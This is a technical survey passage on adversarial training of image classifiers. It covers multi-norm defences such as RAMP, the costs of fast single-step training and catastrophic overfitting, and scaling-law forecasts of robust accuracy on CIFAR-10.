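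$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}=\sqrt{12\times 8/255}\approx 0.61$$

This exceeds the standard L2 radius of 0.5, so a linear classifier that resists L∞ and L1 attacks also resists L2 attacks. Neural networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein tested whether the prediction also holds for them. They fine-tuned networks with several pairs of L∞ and L1 radii that all had the same product, and the networks had similar L2 robustness, as expected from the convex hull.

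Extreme norms adversarial training picks either L∞ or L1 at random for each batch, favouring the norm under which the network currently makes more errors. If the network fails on 90% of images under L1 and 45% under L∞, two-thirds of the batches use L1. The table shows the effect of three epochs of fine-tuning on a small L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network.

| Fine-tuning method | Seconds per epoch | Union accuracy |
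|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.7% |
| One of three norms at random per batch | 161 | 41.0% |
| avg | 479 | 40.6% |
| max | 466 | 42.2% |
| Multi steepest descent | 306 | 42.6% |
| Extreme norms (L∞ or L1 per batch) | 160 | 42.2% |

Eight minutes of fine-tuning raised the network's union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2% but lowered its L∞ accuracy from 48.1% to 44.3%. Training the same network from scratch with the extreme norms gave a union accuracy of 42.4%.

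The method also works on networks that would take a great deal of computing to retrain. Croce and Hein took a large L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network from Gowal and colleagues and raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, though its L∞ accuracy fell by 11.3 points. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised a vision transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%, with radii of 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1.

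These savings depend on starting with a network that is already robust. Croce and Hein found that fine-tuning an ordinary network gave uncompetitive robustness and low clean accuracy. Dropping the L2 attack is safe only if the L2 radius is below the one in the formula. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) raised the L2 radius to 1.5 and trained from scratch. The extreme-norms method then reached a union accuracy of 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for max, which includes L2 attacks.

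### RAMP

Fine-tuning a network on L1 attacks for a single epoch removes much of its existing L∞ robustness. Jiang and Singh designed RAMP to preserve that robustness. For each image in a batch, RAMP generates an L∞ and an L1 adversarial version and trains on whichever has the higher loss, as the max strategy does. If the network still classifies the L∞ version correctly, RAMP also adds a penalty when its predictions for the two versions differ. This trains the network to give the same correct answers under L1 attacks.

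A second component aims to protect clean accuracy. RAMP runs one epoch of ordinary training and one of adversarial training from the same starting weights, then compares the two weight changes layer by layer. It mixes part of the ordinary change into the adversarial one where the two point in broadly the same direction, and discards the ordinary change where they conflict.

RAMP's benefit over simpler methods depends on the setting. When Jiang and Singh trained a small CIFAR-10 network from scratch, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for max. Results varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so the two methods are roughly tied on accuracy, but RAMP takes less computation because it runs two attacks per image instead of three. When they fine-tuned the large network from Gowal and colleagues, RAMP reached 53.3%, compared with 51.6% for the extreme-norms method.

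The largest difference was on ImageNet, where RAMP raised the transformer's union accuracy to 29.1%, while the extreme-norms method reached 23.4%. RAMP's clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. However, Croce and Hein had measured 26.7% for their own method on this network, so part of RAMP's advantage may come from how Jiang and Singh ran the comparison.

### Methods and results in 2026

Joint training now takes about as long as training on one norm. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. This took 51 hours and 47 minutes with L∞ attacks alone, and 12 minutes longer with a random choice between L∞ and L1 for each batch. Fine-tuning has also become routine, according to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025).

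Accuracy has improved more slowly. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues reached a union accuracy of at most 40.6% at the standard radii, below the 44.0% that Croce and Hein had already reached with max. Yan and colleagues were comparing optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, and were not trying to set a record.

Their results also show that the conflict between norms depends on the architecture. A convolutional network trained only against L∞ had a union accuracy of 8.0%, and joint training raised it to 37.7%. For a vision transformer, joint training raised it only from 28.1% to 29.6%. The transformer was less robust to L∞ attacks (31.0%, compared with 44.1%), but nearly all of its protection carried over to L1, so joint training added little.

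*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights and gives a theoretical argument for it based on generalisation bounds. Combining the penalty with RAMP gave small gains on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii.

| L∞ radius | L2 radius | L1 radius | Union accuracy, RAMP | Union accuracy, RAMP with S2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 59.1% | 59.9% |
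| 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | 37.1% | 37.5% |

In their tests of ordinary adversarial training, the penalty added about 20% to the time per epoch. Jin and colleagues do not report how much these union accuracies vary between runs, and gains of 0.4 and 0.8 points are close to the variation that Jiang and Singh found for RAMP at the standard radii. The choice of radii has a far larger effect, since most of the increase from 44.6% to 59.9% comes from using an L∞ radius that is only a quarter of the standard one.

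Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, instead combined layers from several specialised networks. They trained one network against L1 and another against L∞, then found a curved path between the two sets of weights along which every intermediate network was reasonably robust. They picked four networks from this path: the best on clean images and the best under each of the three norms. They copied three layers from each into a combined network, where a small component called a router selects one version of each copied layer for every image.

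On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the combined network had 73.58% clean accuracy and 39.65% union accuracy at radii of 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 75 for L1. A single network taken from such a path had 37.52% union accuracy, and multi steepest descent had 35.84%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the union accuracies at the standard CIFAR-10 radii were 18.23%, 15.86% and 15.21%, in the same order. Zhang and Wang did not compare their method with RAMP or extreme-norms training. The ImageNet-100 result is also not comparable with RAMP's 29.1%, because RAMP was tested on ten times as many classes and with an L1 radius more than three times as large.

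A router also gives the attacker a new target. Tramèr and Boneh had warned that a combination of two classifiers, each robust to one perturbation type, may be robust to neither. Zhang and Wang tested this with an L∞ attack that pushes the router towards the L1 specialist and makes that specialist fail. Accuracy under this attack was 38.18% on ImageNet-100 and 14.58% on CIFAR-100, both lower than the union accuracies they report. Union accuracy counts only images classified correctly under every permitted attack, so if these figures describe the whole network, the reported union accuracies are too high. On CIFAR-100, the corrected value would be lower than the union accuracy of either simpler method, neither of which has a router to attack.

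Zhang and Wang limited the damage by using only specialists that were also fairly robust in the other norms. When they relaxed this rule on ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 41.96% to 47.53% under the standard L∞ attack but fell to 15.67% under the router attack, so a defender who ran only the standard test would have chosen the more vulnerable network.

### How much conflict between norms remains

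The table below extends Tramèr and Boneh's comparison with specialists to the later results. The specialists in each row share an architecture, and each was trained or fine-tuned against a single norm. The second column gives the lowest score any of them achieved against its own norm. The joint figures in the last three rows are Jiang and Singh's best results with RAMP.

| Network and dataset | Weakest specialist | Best joint network (union) | Gap |
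|---|---|---|---|
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10, two norms at smaller radii | 66.2% | 61.1% | 5.1 points |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10, three norms | 48.1% | 44.6% | 3.5 points |
| Large convolutional network with extra data, CIFAR-10, three norms | 65.6% | 53.3% | 12.3 points |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet, three norms | 33.9% | 29.1% | 4.8 points |

Most of the gap between norms therefore came from training on only one of them. For the small CIFAR-10 network, joint training raised union accuracy from 6.3% to within four points of the weakest specialist. The network's remaining weakness comes mainly from the general difficulty of resisting L∞ attacks, which limits even a network trained only against them.

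The 12-point gap for the large network is harder to explain. Its joint version was only briefly fine-tuned after long training against L∞, and Croce and Hein found that union accuracy kept rising with more epochs of fine-tuning. Longer joint training might close part of the gap, but the published results do not show how much. None of these figures supports the strict incompatibility of Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, under which joint training could do no better than guessing.

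### Blending two kinds of attack

Union accuracy is measured against an attacker who picks one perturbation type for each image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who mixes two types and divides the budget between them. For example, an attacker who splits the budget evenly between L∞ noise and rotation may use half the L∞ radius, half the maximum angle and half the maximum shift.

For two norms, such a blend gains nothing against a linear classifier. If the attacker spends a share β of the budget on L∞ noise and the rest on L1 noise, the score falls by

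$$\beta\,\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1+(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$$

where w stands for the classifier's weights. This is a weighted average of the damage from the two pure attacks, so it can never exceed the larger of them. Rotations don't follow this rule, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that on their artificial task, adding L∞ noise to a rotation makes a stronger attack even against linear classifiers.

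Real networks trained on both pure attacks with the max strategy behaved much as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, blending L∞ and L1 noise reduced accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Blending L∞ noise with rotations and shifts reduced it from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Good union accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to protection against blends of norms, but it overstates protection when the attacker can also rotate or shift the image.

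### Attacks that no norm describes

An attacker can also use types of changes that were not included in training. Kang and colleagues built a benchmark of such unforeseen attacks, including artificial fog and snow, striped noise, elastic distortion and changes to an image's JPEG encoding. For each type, the attacker searches for the version most likely to cause an error, such as a particular pattern of snowflakes. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks on these five attacks and three others, which alter a few pixels, a patch of the image or a frame around it.

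They also included a network from Laidlaw and colleagues, who had proposed perceptual adversarial training to avoid choosing a norm. It keeps the min-max objective but limits the attacker with a learned distance, which is the difference between a neural network's internal responses to the original and altered images. This distance matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do, so one limit could in principle cover many kinds of change that people barely notice.

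| Training | Fog | Snow | JPEG | Average of all eight attacks | Union of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.3% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ | 36.0% | 35.9% | 5.1% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| Against L1 | 35.6% | 20.6% | 25.5% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| Perceptual distance | 53.5% | 25.6% | 13.7% | 33.9% | 8.0% |
| Three norms, max | 34.5% | 35.0% | 33.5% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| Extreme norms (L∞ and L1) | 34.8% | 33.4% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

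Training on several norms gave the best overall protection against the eight attacks, even though none of them was used in training. Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all eight attacks, was nearly double that of the best single-norm network. But even the best network, which had 79.1% clean accuracy, had a union accuracy of less than one in six. Every network trained on norms did worse against fog than the ordinary network.

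Perceptual training was the best defence against fog but did not provide general protection. This is weak evidence against the approach, because Croce and Hein tested only one perceptually trained network, and it had a different architecture from the others.

Jiang and Singh ran a similar test with six unseen attacks and found a smaller benefit. Union accuracy was 19.1% for an L∞-trained network, 21.9% for the extreme-norms method, 24.4% for max and 26.1% for RAMP. Their attacks were probably weaker than Croce and Hein's. An L∞-trained network of the same architecture kept 55.5% accuracy against their attack that changes a limited number of pixels, but only 7.3% against Croce and Hein's version. Both teams found that joint training also helps against attacks outside the norms it covers, but how much it helps depends on the choice and strength of those attacks.

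## What each training step costs, and how cheaper steps fail

Training on one randomly chosen norm per batch removes most of the extra work of defending against several norms, but every batch still needs a multi-step attack. Cutting that attack to a single step can save more than half of the training time, but training can then fail suddenly and leave a network that resists the single-step attack but almost no other attacks.

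### The work in one update

A forward pass computes the network's prediction. The backward pass computes two sets of gradients of the loss, one with respect to each layer's weights and one with respect to each layer's inputs. Each set takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step takes about as much as three forward passes.

An attack step changes the image but not the weights, so it can skip the weight calculation and takes only two units. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues counted the FLOPs (arithmetic operations) in one TRADES update with a ten-step attack.

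| Part of the update | Work, in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Prediction for the clean image, which the attack tries to move away from | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass to the image | 20 |
| Predictions for the clean and attacked images, to compute the loss | 2 |
| Full backward pass for both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The total is nine times the three units of an ordinary training step. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used a simpler count of K + 1 passes for K attack steps. This count treats each attack step as a full training step, so ten attack steps give eleven passes.

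The min-max objective takes less work than TRADES, since it needs only one prediction and one backward pass after the attack. By the same count, its cost relative to ordinary training is

$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

which is 7.7 for ten steps and 5.7 for seven. Training time does not follow the arithmetic exactly. For seven-step training on CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues report 5,418 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training. That is a factor of 6.9, between the 5.7 of this formula and the 8 of their own.

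With a slowdown of this size, most research groups could not run adversarial training on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues report that Xie and colleagues used 128 V100 graphics processors and Kannan and colleagues used 53 P100s. Training on single-step attacks takes less computation, but networks trained this way had so far failed against multi-step attacks.

### "Free" training: one gradient for two purposes

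Shafahi and colleagues computed the attack from the backward pass that training already needs. That pass produces the gradient for the weights, and extending it by one layer also gives the gradient for the image. The program uses the weight gradient to update the weights and the image gradient to move the perturbation by a full step of size ε, then clips the perturbation to the ε-ball.

One step per image would make a weak attack, so the program trains on each batch m times in a row. Each repeat improves the perturbation and also updates the weights. The next batch starts from the previous batch's final perturbation. To keep the total work constant, the program divides the number of passes through the dataset by m.

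With eight repeats on CIFAR-10, training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. The network had 86.0% accuracy on clean images and 46.3% under a 20-step PGD attack with ten random restarts, compared with 87.3% and 45.5% for the network trained with seven-step PGD. Fewer repeats gave a weaker defence. With two, clean accuracy was 91.5% and robust accuracy was 33.4%. On ImageNet, the method took about two days on four P100 GPUs.

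### "Fast" training: one step from a random start

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to the single-step attack. Their main change was to start each attack at a random point in the ball. The attack then takes one step slightly larger than the radius (10/255 for a radius of 8/255) and clips the result back to the ball. Each batch needs one backward pass for the attack and another for the weights, so an epoch takes about twice as long as an ordinary one.

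They also borrowed two techniques from competitions to speed up ordinary training. A cyclic learning rate makes the weight updates larger and then smaller over the run, so training needs fewer epochs. Mixed-precision arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers where possible. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with both techniques, under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
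|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |
| "Free", eight repeats | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| Single step of 10/255, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Single step of 8/255, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| Single step of 16/255, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that single-step training is as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD training in 2017. But in Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD training with the same speed-ups is 4.6 points more robust than single-step training, though it takes more than five times as long.

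Their best-known result is a CIFAR-10 network that reached 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training, compared with about 80 hours for the original PGD method. Most of that saving came from the new techniques and a smaller network rather than from changing the attack, since seven-step PGD with both reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. Replacing the seven steps with one cut the time from 17.5 minutes to 6.3.

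Single-step training also gave real robustness on MNIST, at least for small networks. Wong and colleagues used an exact verification method that covers every change within a radius of 0.1. They confirmed robust accuracy of 96.8% for the single-step network and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD.

On ImageNet, single-step training took 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards and gave 43.4% robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255. "Free" training reached 43.3% in 52 hours on the same machine, and mixed precision would have cut that to 39 hours. Single-step training gave lower clean accuracy, 60.9% compared with 64.4% for "free" training.

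### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes steadily more robust for many epochs, then loses nearly all its robustness to PGD, often within a single epoch. It still withstands the single-step attack, so a developer who monitors only that attack will think training is going well.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a CIFAR-10 network whose robustness collapsed at around epoch 23. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

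Their explanation starts from the conditions under which a single step is enough. If the gradient is the same everywhere in the perturbation ball, the loss is locally linear, and one full step is the best possible attack, as it is against a linear classifier. They measured how close a network is to this ideal with the gradient alignment,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

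where η is a random change within the ball. The value is 1 if the two gradients always point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The gradient at the starting point then gave almost no information about the rest of the ball, so the single-step attack no longer found harmful changes and the network was no longer training on them.

The same thing can happen in a very small network. In one with a single layer of four filters, one filter became an edge detector that greatly amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find specific filters that caused the problem in deep networks.

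### Why a random start helps, up to a point

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start works because it makes the attacks more varied. Without a random start, every input value changes by exactly the radius or not at all. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by making all ten-step PGD perturbations end at corners of the ball. The variety turned out to be unnecessary, as robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD.

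They argued instead that a random start makes the perturbation smaller. For a radius of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the typical change to each value is about 7/255, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. If so, a shorter step without randomness should work just as well, and it did. A plain step of 7/255 gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for a plain step of 8/255. All three runs stopped before any collapse.

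A random start therefore raises the radius at which training collapses but doesn't prevent the collapse. On CIFAR-10, it extended the usable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. "Free" training and two-step PGD also collapsed at larger radii. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), a network trained without random starts overfitted and lost its robustness several times, but a few batches of PGD training restored it each time.

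On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while training without one did not. This reverses the earlier pattern, but they did not repeat the ImageNet runs because of the computation involved, so it could be chance.

### A boundary that bends around the training point

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, studied the images that lie between the original and the attacked one. Suppose the original shows a dog, and the single-step attack changes every pixel value by 8/255. After the collapse, the network classifies both the original and the fully attacked image as a dog, but a smaller change in the same direction can make it get the image wrong.

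Single-step training uses only the end of the step, so the network can reduce its training loss by bending the decision boundary around that one point, while still misclassifying points on the way there. PGD takes shorter steps and finds those points. This could not happen if the loss were linear, because it would rise steadily along the whole step.

Kim and colleagues measured this distortion on images that the network classified correctly both before the attack and after the full step. They tested 100 points along each step and counted the images misclassified at any of them. In a 200-epoch run with random starts, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as PGD accuracy fell. It disappeared around epoch 45 and robustness returned, but after epoch 72 distortion came back and robustness never recovered. Networks trained with two-step PGD or TRADES showed no distortion at any stage.

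This distortion is a different problem from the misplaced boundaries that adversarial training is said to cause by copying labels. PGD training also copies labels but did not cause this distortion, which comes from cutting the attack's computation too far.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found the same pattern across step sizes. They attacked a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255, using single steps of other sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has adapted to particular perturbation sizes.

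### Why training does not repair the damage

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights every few batches and found that the main fall in robustness took about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly. The averaged network still had 44–46% robust accuracy throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Since the loss is almost flat along this path, it provides little gradient to move the weights back. The measurements support this account well for the networks tested, but the mathematical argument is informal.

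Another explanation for the collapse, from *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), is that the network forgets features that several classes share, such as the wheels on cars and trucks. The paper's measure of these features drops sharply when the collapse occurs, but this correlation doesn't establish whether the forgetting causes the collapse or results from it.

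### Remedies and what they add

The simplest remedy is to test the network with PGD during training and stop before the collapse. This needs little computation, but the network trains for less time. Wong and colleagues used it with the single-step method without a random start and recovered 38.9% robust accuracy, with clean accuracy of only 71.1%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion added GradAlign, a penalty for low gradient alignment. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, four times the usual radius. However, it requires differentiating through a gradient, so training took about three times as long as plain single-step training, which lost much of the time saved by using a single step.

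Kim and colleagues checked several points along the step and trained on the first one that the network got wrong. Each check needs only a forward pass. With three checks, training took 3.9 hours, compared with 3.2 for the fast method and 11.1 for seven-step PGD. There was no collapse, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.3%. Two-step PGD reached 34.8% in 4.5 hours, only 36 minutes longer.

More recent methods adjust the attack with almost no extra work. SORA, from Teymourian and colleagues, compares the gradient g at the random start with the gradient g′ at the attacked image. The program has already computed both, apart from one extra layer in the backward pass. It then sets the step size for the next batch:

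$$\alpha^*=\min\left(2\varepsilon,\;\frac{0.02}{1-v}\right), \qquad v=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

The value v is a running average over recent batches. When the loss is nearly linear, v is close to 1 and the step has its maximum size of 2ε. The program also uses this maximum if v reaches 1 or more. At a radius of 8/255, a v of 0.5 gives a step of about 10/255, and a v of 0 gives about 5/255. Each colour value moves by a random amount between zero and the chosen step, which also stops the network from adapting to one step size.

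SORA almost always used the maximum step on CIFAR-10, so the adjustment made little difference. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images. SORA had 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM, an earlier method that uses larger random starts, had 1.9%. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the earlier methods and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets. A remedy that works on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on a developer's own data.

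*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm of the single-step attack. The basic method takes 2% longer than plain single-step training. With a noisy start and a consistency term added, it reached 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

If robust accuracy on a small validation set falls more than eight points below its best value, Pan's remedy replaces the weights with their running average, then continues training. Small changes in the threshold can matter. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack, while a threshold of ten triggered the reset one epoch too late and left 7.9%. The reset also fails for plain single-step training, where the average eventually drifts as well, so Pan combined it with penalties on the difference between predictions on clean and attacked inputs.

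Half of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. Pan calculates that, with so few runs, the true failure rate with the reset could still be as high as 53%. Pan also reports one collapse that the validation test missed.

### How much of the expense is gone

Published training times are hard to compare because the networks, schedules and hardware differ. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same small network for 100 epochs with each of about twenty methods. The benchmark keeps the version of each network with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so a method that collapses is usually scored on a version from before the collapse. The table gives selected CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The last row shows Pan's later method, tested under the same protocol.

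| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Time relative to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 100% |
| Single step, no random start | 69.2% | 37.3% | 28% |
| Single step, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 27% |
| Checks along the step (Kim and colleagues) | 84.8% | 38.3% | 30% |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 28% |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 80% |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 42% |
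| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 37% |
| Penalties and reset (Pan) | not given | 50.5% | 54% |

NuAT penalises differences between clean and attacked predictions, and LIET, a 2025 method that Pan co-developed, removes label information during training. Both come within half a point of PGD's score in less than half the time. PGD without weight averaging scored 44.3%, so comparing the single-step methods with that version would make them look better than they are.

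Even after a remedy, accuracy under PGD can overstate robustness. The method from Kim and colleagues kept 51.5% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. PGD training with weight averaging kept 54.2% and 50.5% under the same two attacks.

The ranking changes on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for PGD with averaging. LIET reached 26.6% in a third of PGD's training time, but its clean accuracy was seven points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, LIET matched PGD with 40% of the training time, while GradAlign took longer to train than PGD.

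The best single-step methods have therefore cut training time by roughly 60% at the standard radius on small images, with little or no loss of robustness. They are still slower than ordinary training. If plain single-step training takes twice as long as ordinary training, as Wong and colleagues estimated, LIET takes nearly three times as long. Ten-step attacks also remained common in training the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, including Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting model.

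## What more computing power buys on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Faster training steps matter most if developers can use the time saved to make networks more robust. On CIFAR-10, larger training runs produce more robust networks, but the gains shrink quickly. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this with hundreds of runs and predicted that current methods will never get far past 90% robust accuracy at the usual L∞ radius of 8/255. On ImageNet, training on a much larger set of images has brought bigger gains, with no plateau so far.

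### A formula fitted to hundreds of training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues did 238 training runs with WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks that researchers often use for this problem. They used eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, to fit their formulas. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they trained on synthetic images from generative models, in sets of 5 million to 100 million. Each network saw almost every image just once.

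They also varied the quality of the images, partly by stopping a generator after fewer steps. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images. A score of 0 means the statistics match. The best of their seven sets scored 1.65 and the worst 35.54.

They then looked for a formula that would predict a network's loss from its size and its training data. For images of perfect quality, their main formula is

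$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. L is the test-set TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images.

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Because the exponents are small, halving the first term requires a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second requires about 20 times as many images. Computation grows with the product of network size and number of images, so halving both terms requires more than 350 times as much computation.

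Worse images raise E. For a set with an FID of 1.76, close to the best available, it is 0.56.

The formula also helps to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, an earlier leading network with 267 million weights was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point more than the earlier network.

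They then trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images with some real ones mixed in. Its accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, where the previous record was 71.07%. The run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

### The predicted plateau and the 10³⁰ estimate

Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss into accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

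$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

The predicted plateau near 90% comes from a loss of 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%. The table applies the published values to larger computing budgets, assuming perfect synthetic images and the best split of each budget between network size and data. These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack and tend to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

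| Training computation (FLOPs) | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 78% |
| 10²³ | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 86% |
| 10²⁷ | 87% |
| 10³⁰ | 89% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

Each hundredfold increase in computation removes only about 40% of the remaining distance to the plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 700 million times the computation used in their record run. This would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of 2024.

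Companies seldom disclose how much computation their largest models take, so we cannot compare the estimate exactly with the training runs of 2026. But even a million of these GPUs, running at full speed for a year, would complete only about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, one seventy-fifth of the estimate. More efficient training steps would not close this gap, since removing the entire ninefold overhead of a ten-step TRADES update would still leave more than 10²⁹ FLOPs.

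### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A plateau below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from attacked images that nobody can classify correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the second explanation using the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their record model. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, sorted the attacked versions into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. The people then classified the original versions.

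On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly a quarter below their accuracy on the originals. GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the whole test set by assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, as the model had. This gave an average of 90.46%.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer fit their labels. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack produced what looked like an object of another class, and most raters made the same mistake as the model. The rest showed no clear object.

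| Test images | Model | Model plus average human |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| Without the 727 invalid images | 79.49% | 96.46% |

The last column counts the images the model classified correctly, plus the average number of its errors that a person would have corrected.

Invalid images therefore account for just over a quarter of the model's errors. The other 1,902 errors are on images that at least some raters could still recognise. But the invalid images mean that the benchmark cannot be solved completely at this radius, because it scores some correct answers as wrong. More computing power cannot remove this limit, which comes from the choice of norm and radius and from the assumption that labels never change.

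The estimate of human accuracy is rough. All three raters belonged to the research team. The images they saw had been changed to fool the model, and changes designed to fool people might have lowered their scores further. The 90.46% figure is also an upper estimate because it assumes that people would get the other 7,371 images right. But the raters had no special training in the task, so more practice might have raised their scores.

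The raters also got more than one in ten of the original images wrong, so some of the 727 were probably hard to recognise before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial images fool people more easily when they are built against a robust network, so attacks on a more robust model might produce a larger share of invalid images.

### How well the forecast holds up

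The human estimate of 90.46% is very close to the predicted plateau of 89.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues treat this as support for the formula, but either figure could easily be wrong by several points.

The formula works well near the data used to fit it. It accurately predicted the losses for two sets of synthetic images left out of the fit. For the record run, which took about six times as much computation as the largest fitted run, its predicted accuracy is within about a percentage point of the measured one. But 10³⁰ FLOPs is about four billion times the computation used in the largest fitted run.

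Predictions this far out depend heavily on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a version in which poor images limit the benefit of more data. Its E is 0.52, which puts the plateau at about 87%. A third version, a plain power law, has no plateau. For 10²⁵ FLOPs and images with an FID of 1.76, the plain power law predicts a loss of 0.50, while the two versions with a plateau predict 0.61 and 0.63. The straight-line conversion turns these losses into accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The conversion adds uncertainty, because the researchers fitted the line to networks with much higher losses than these.

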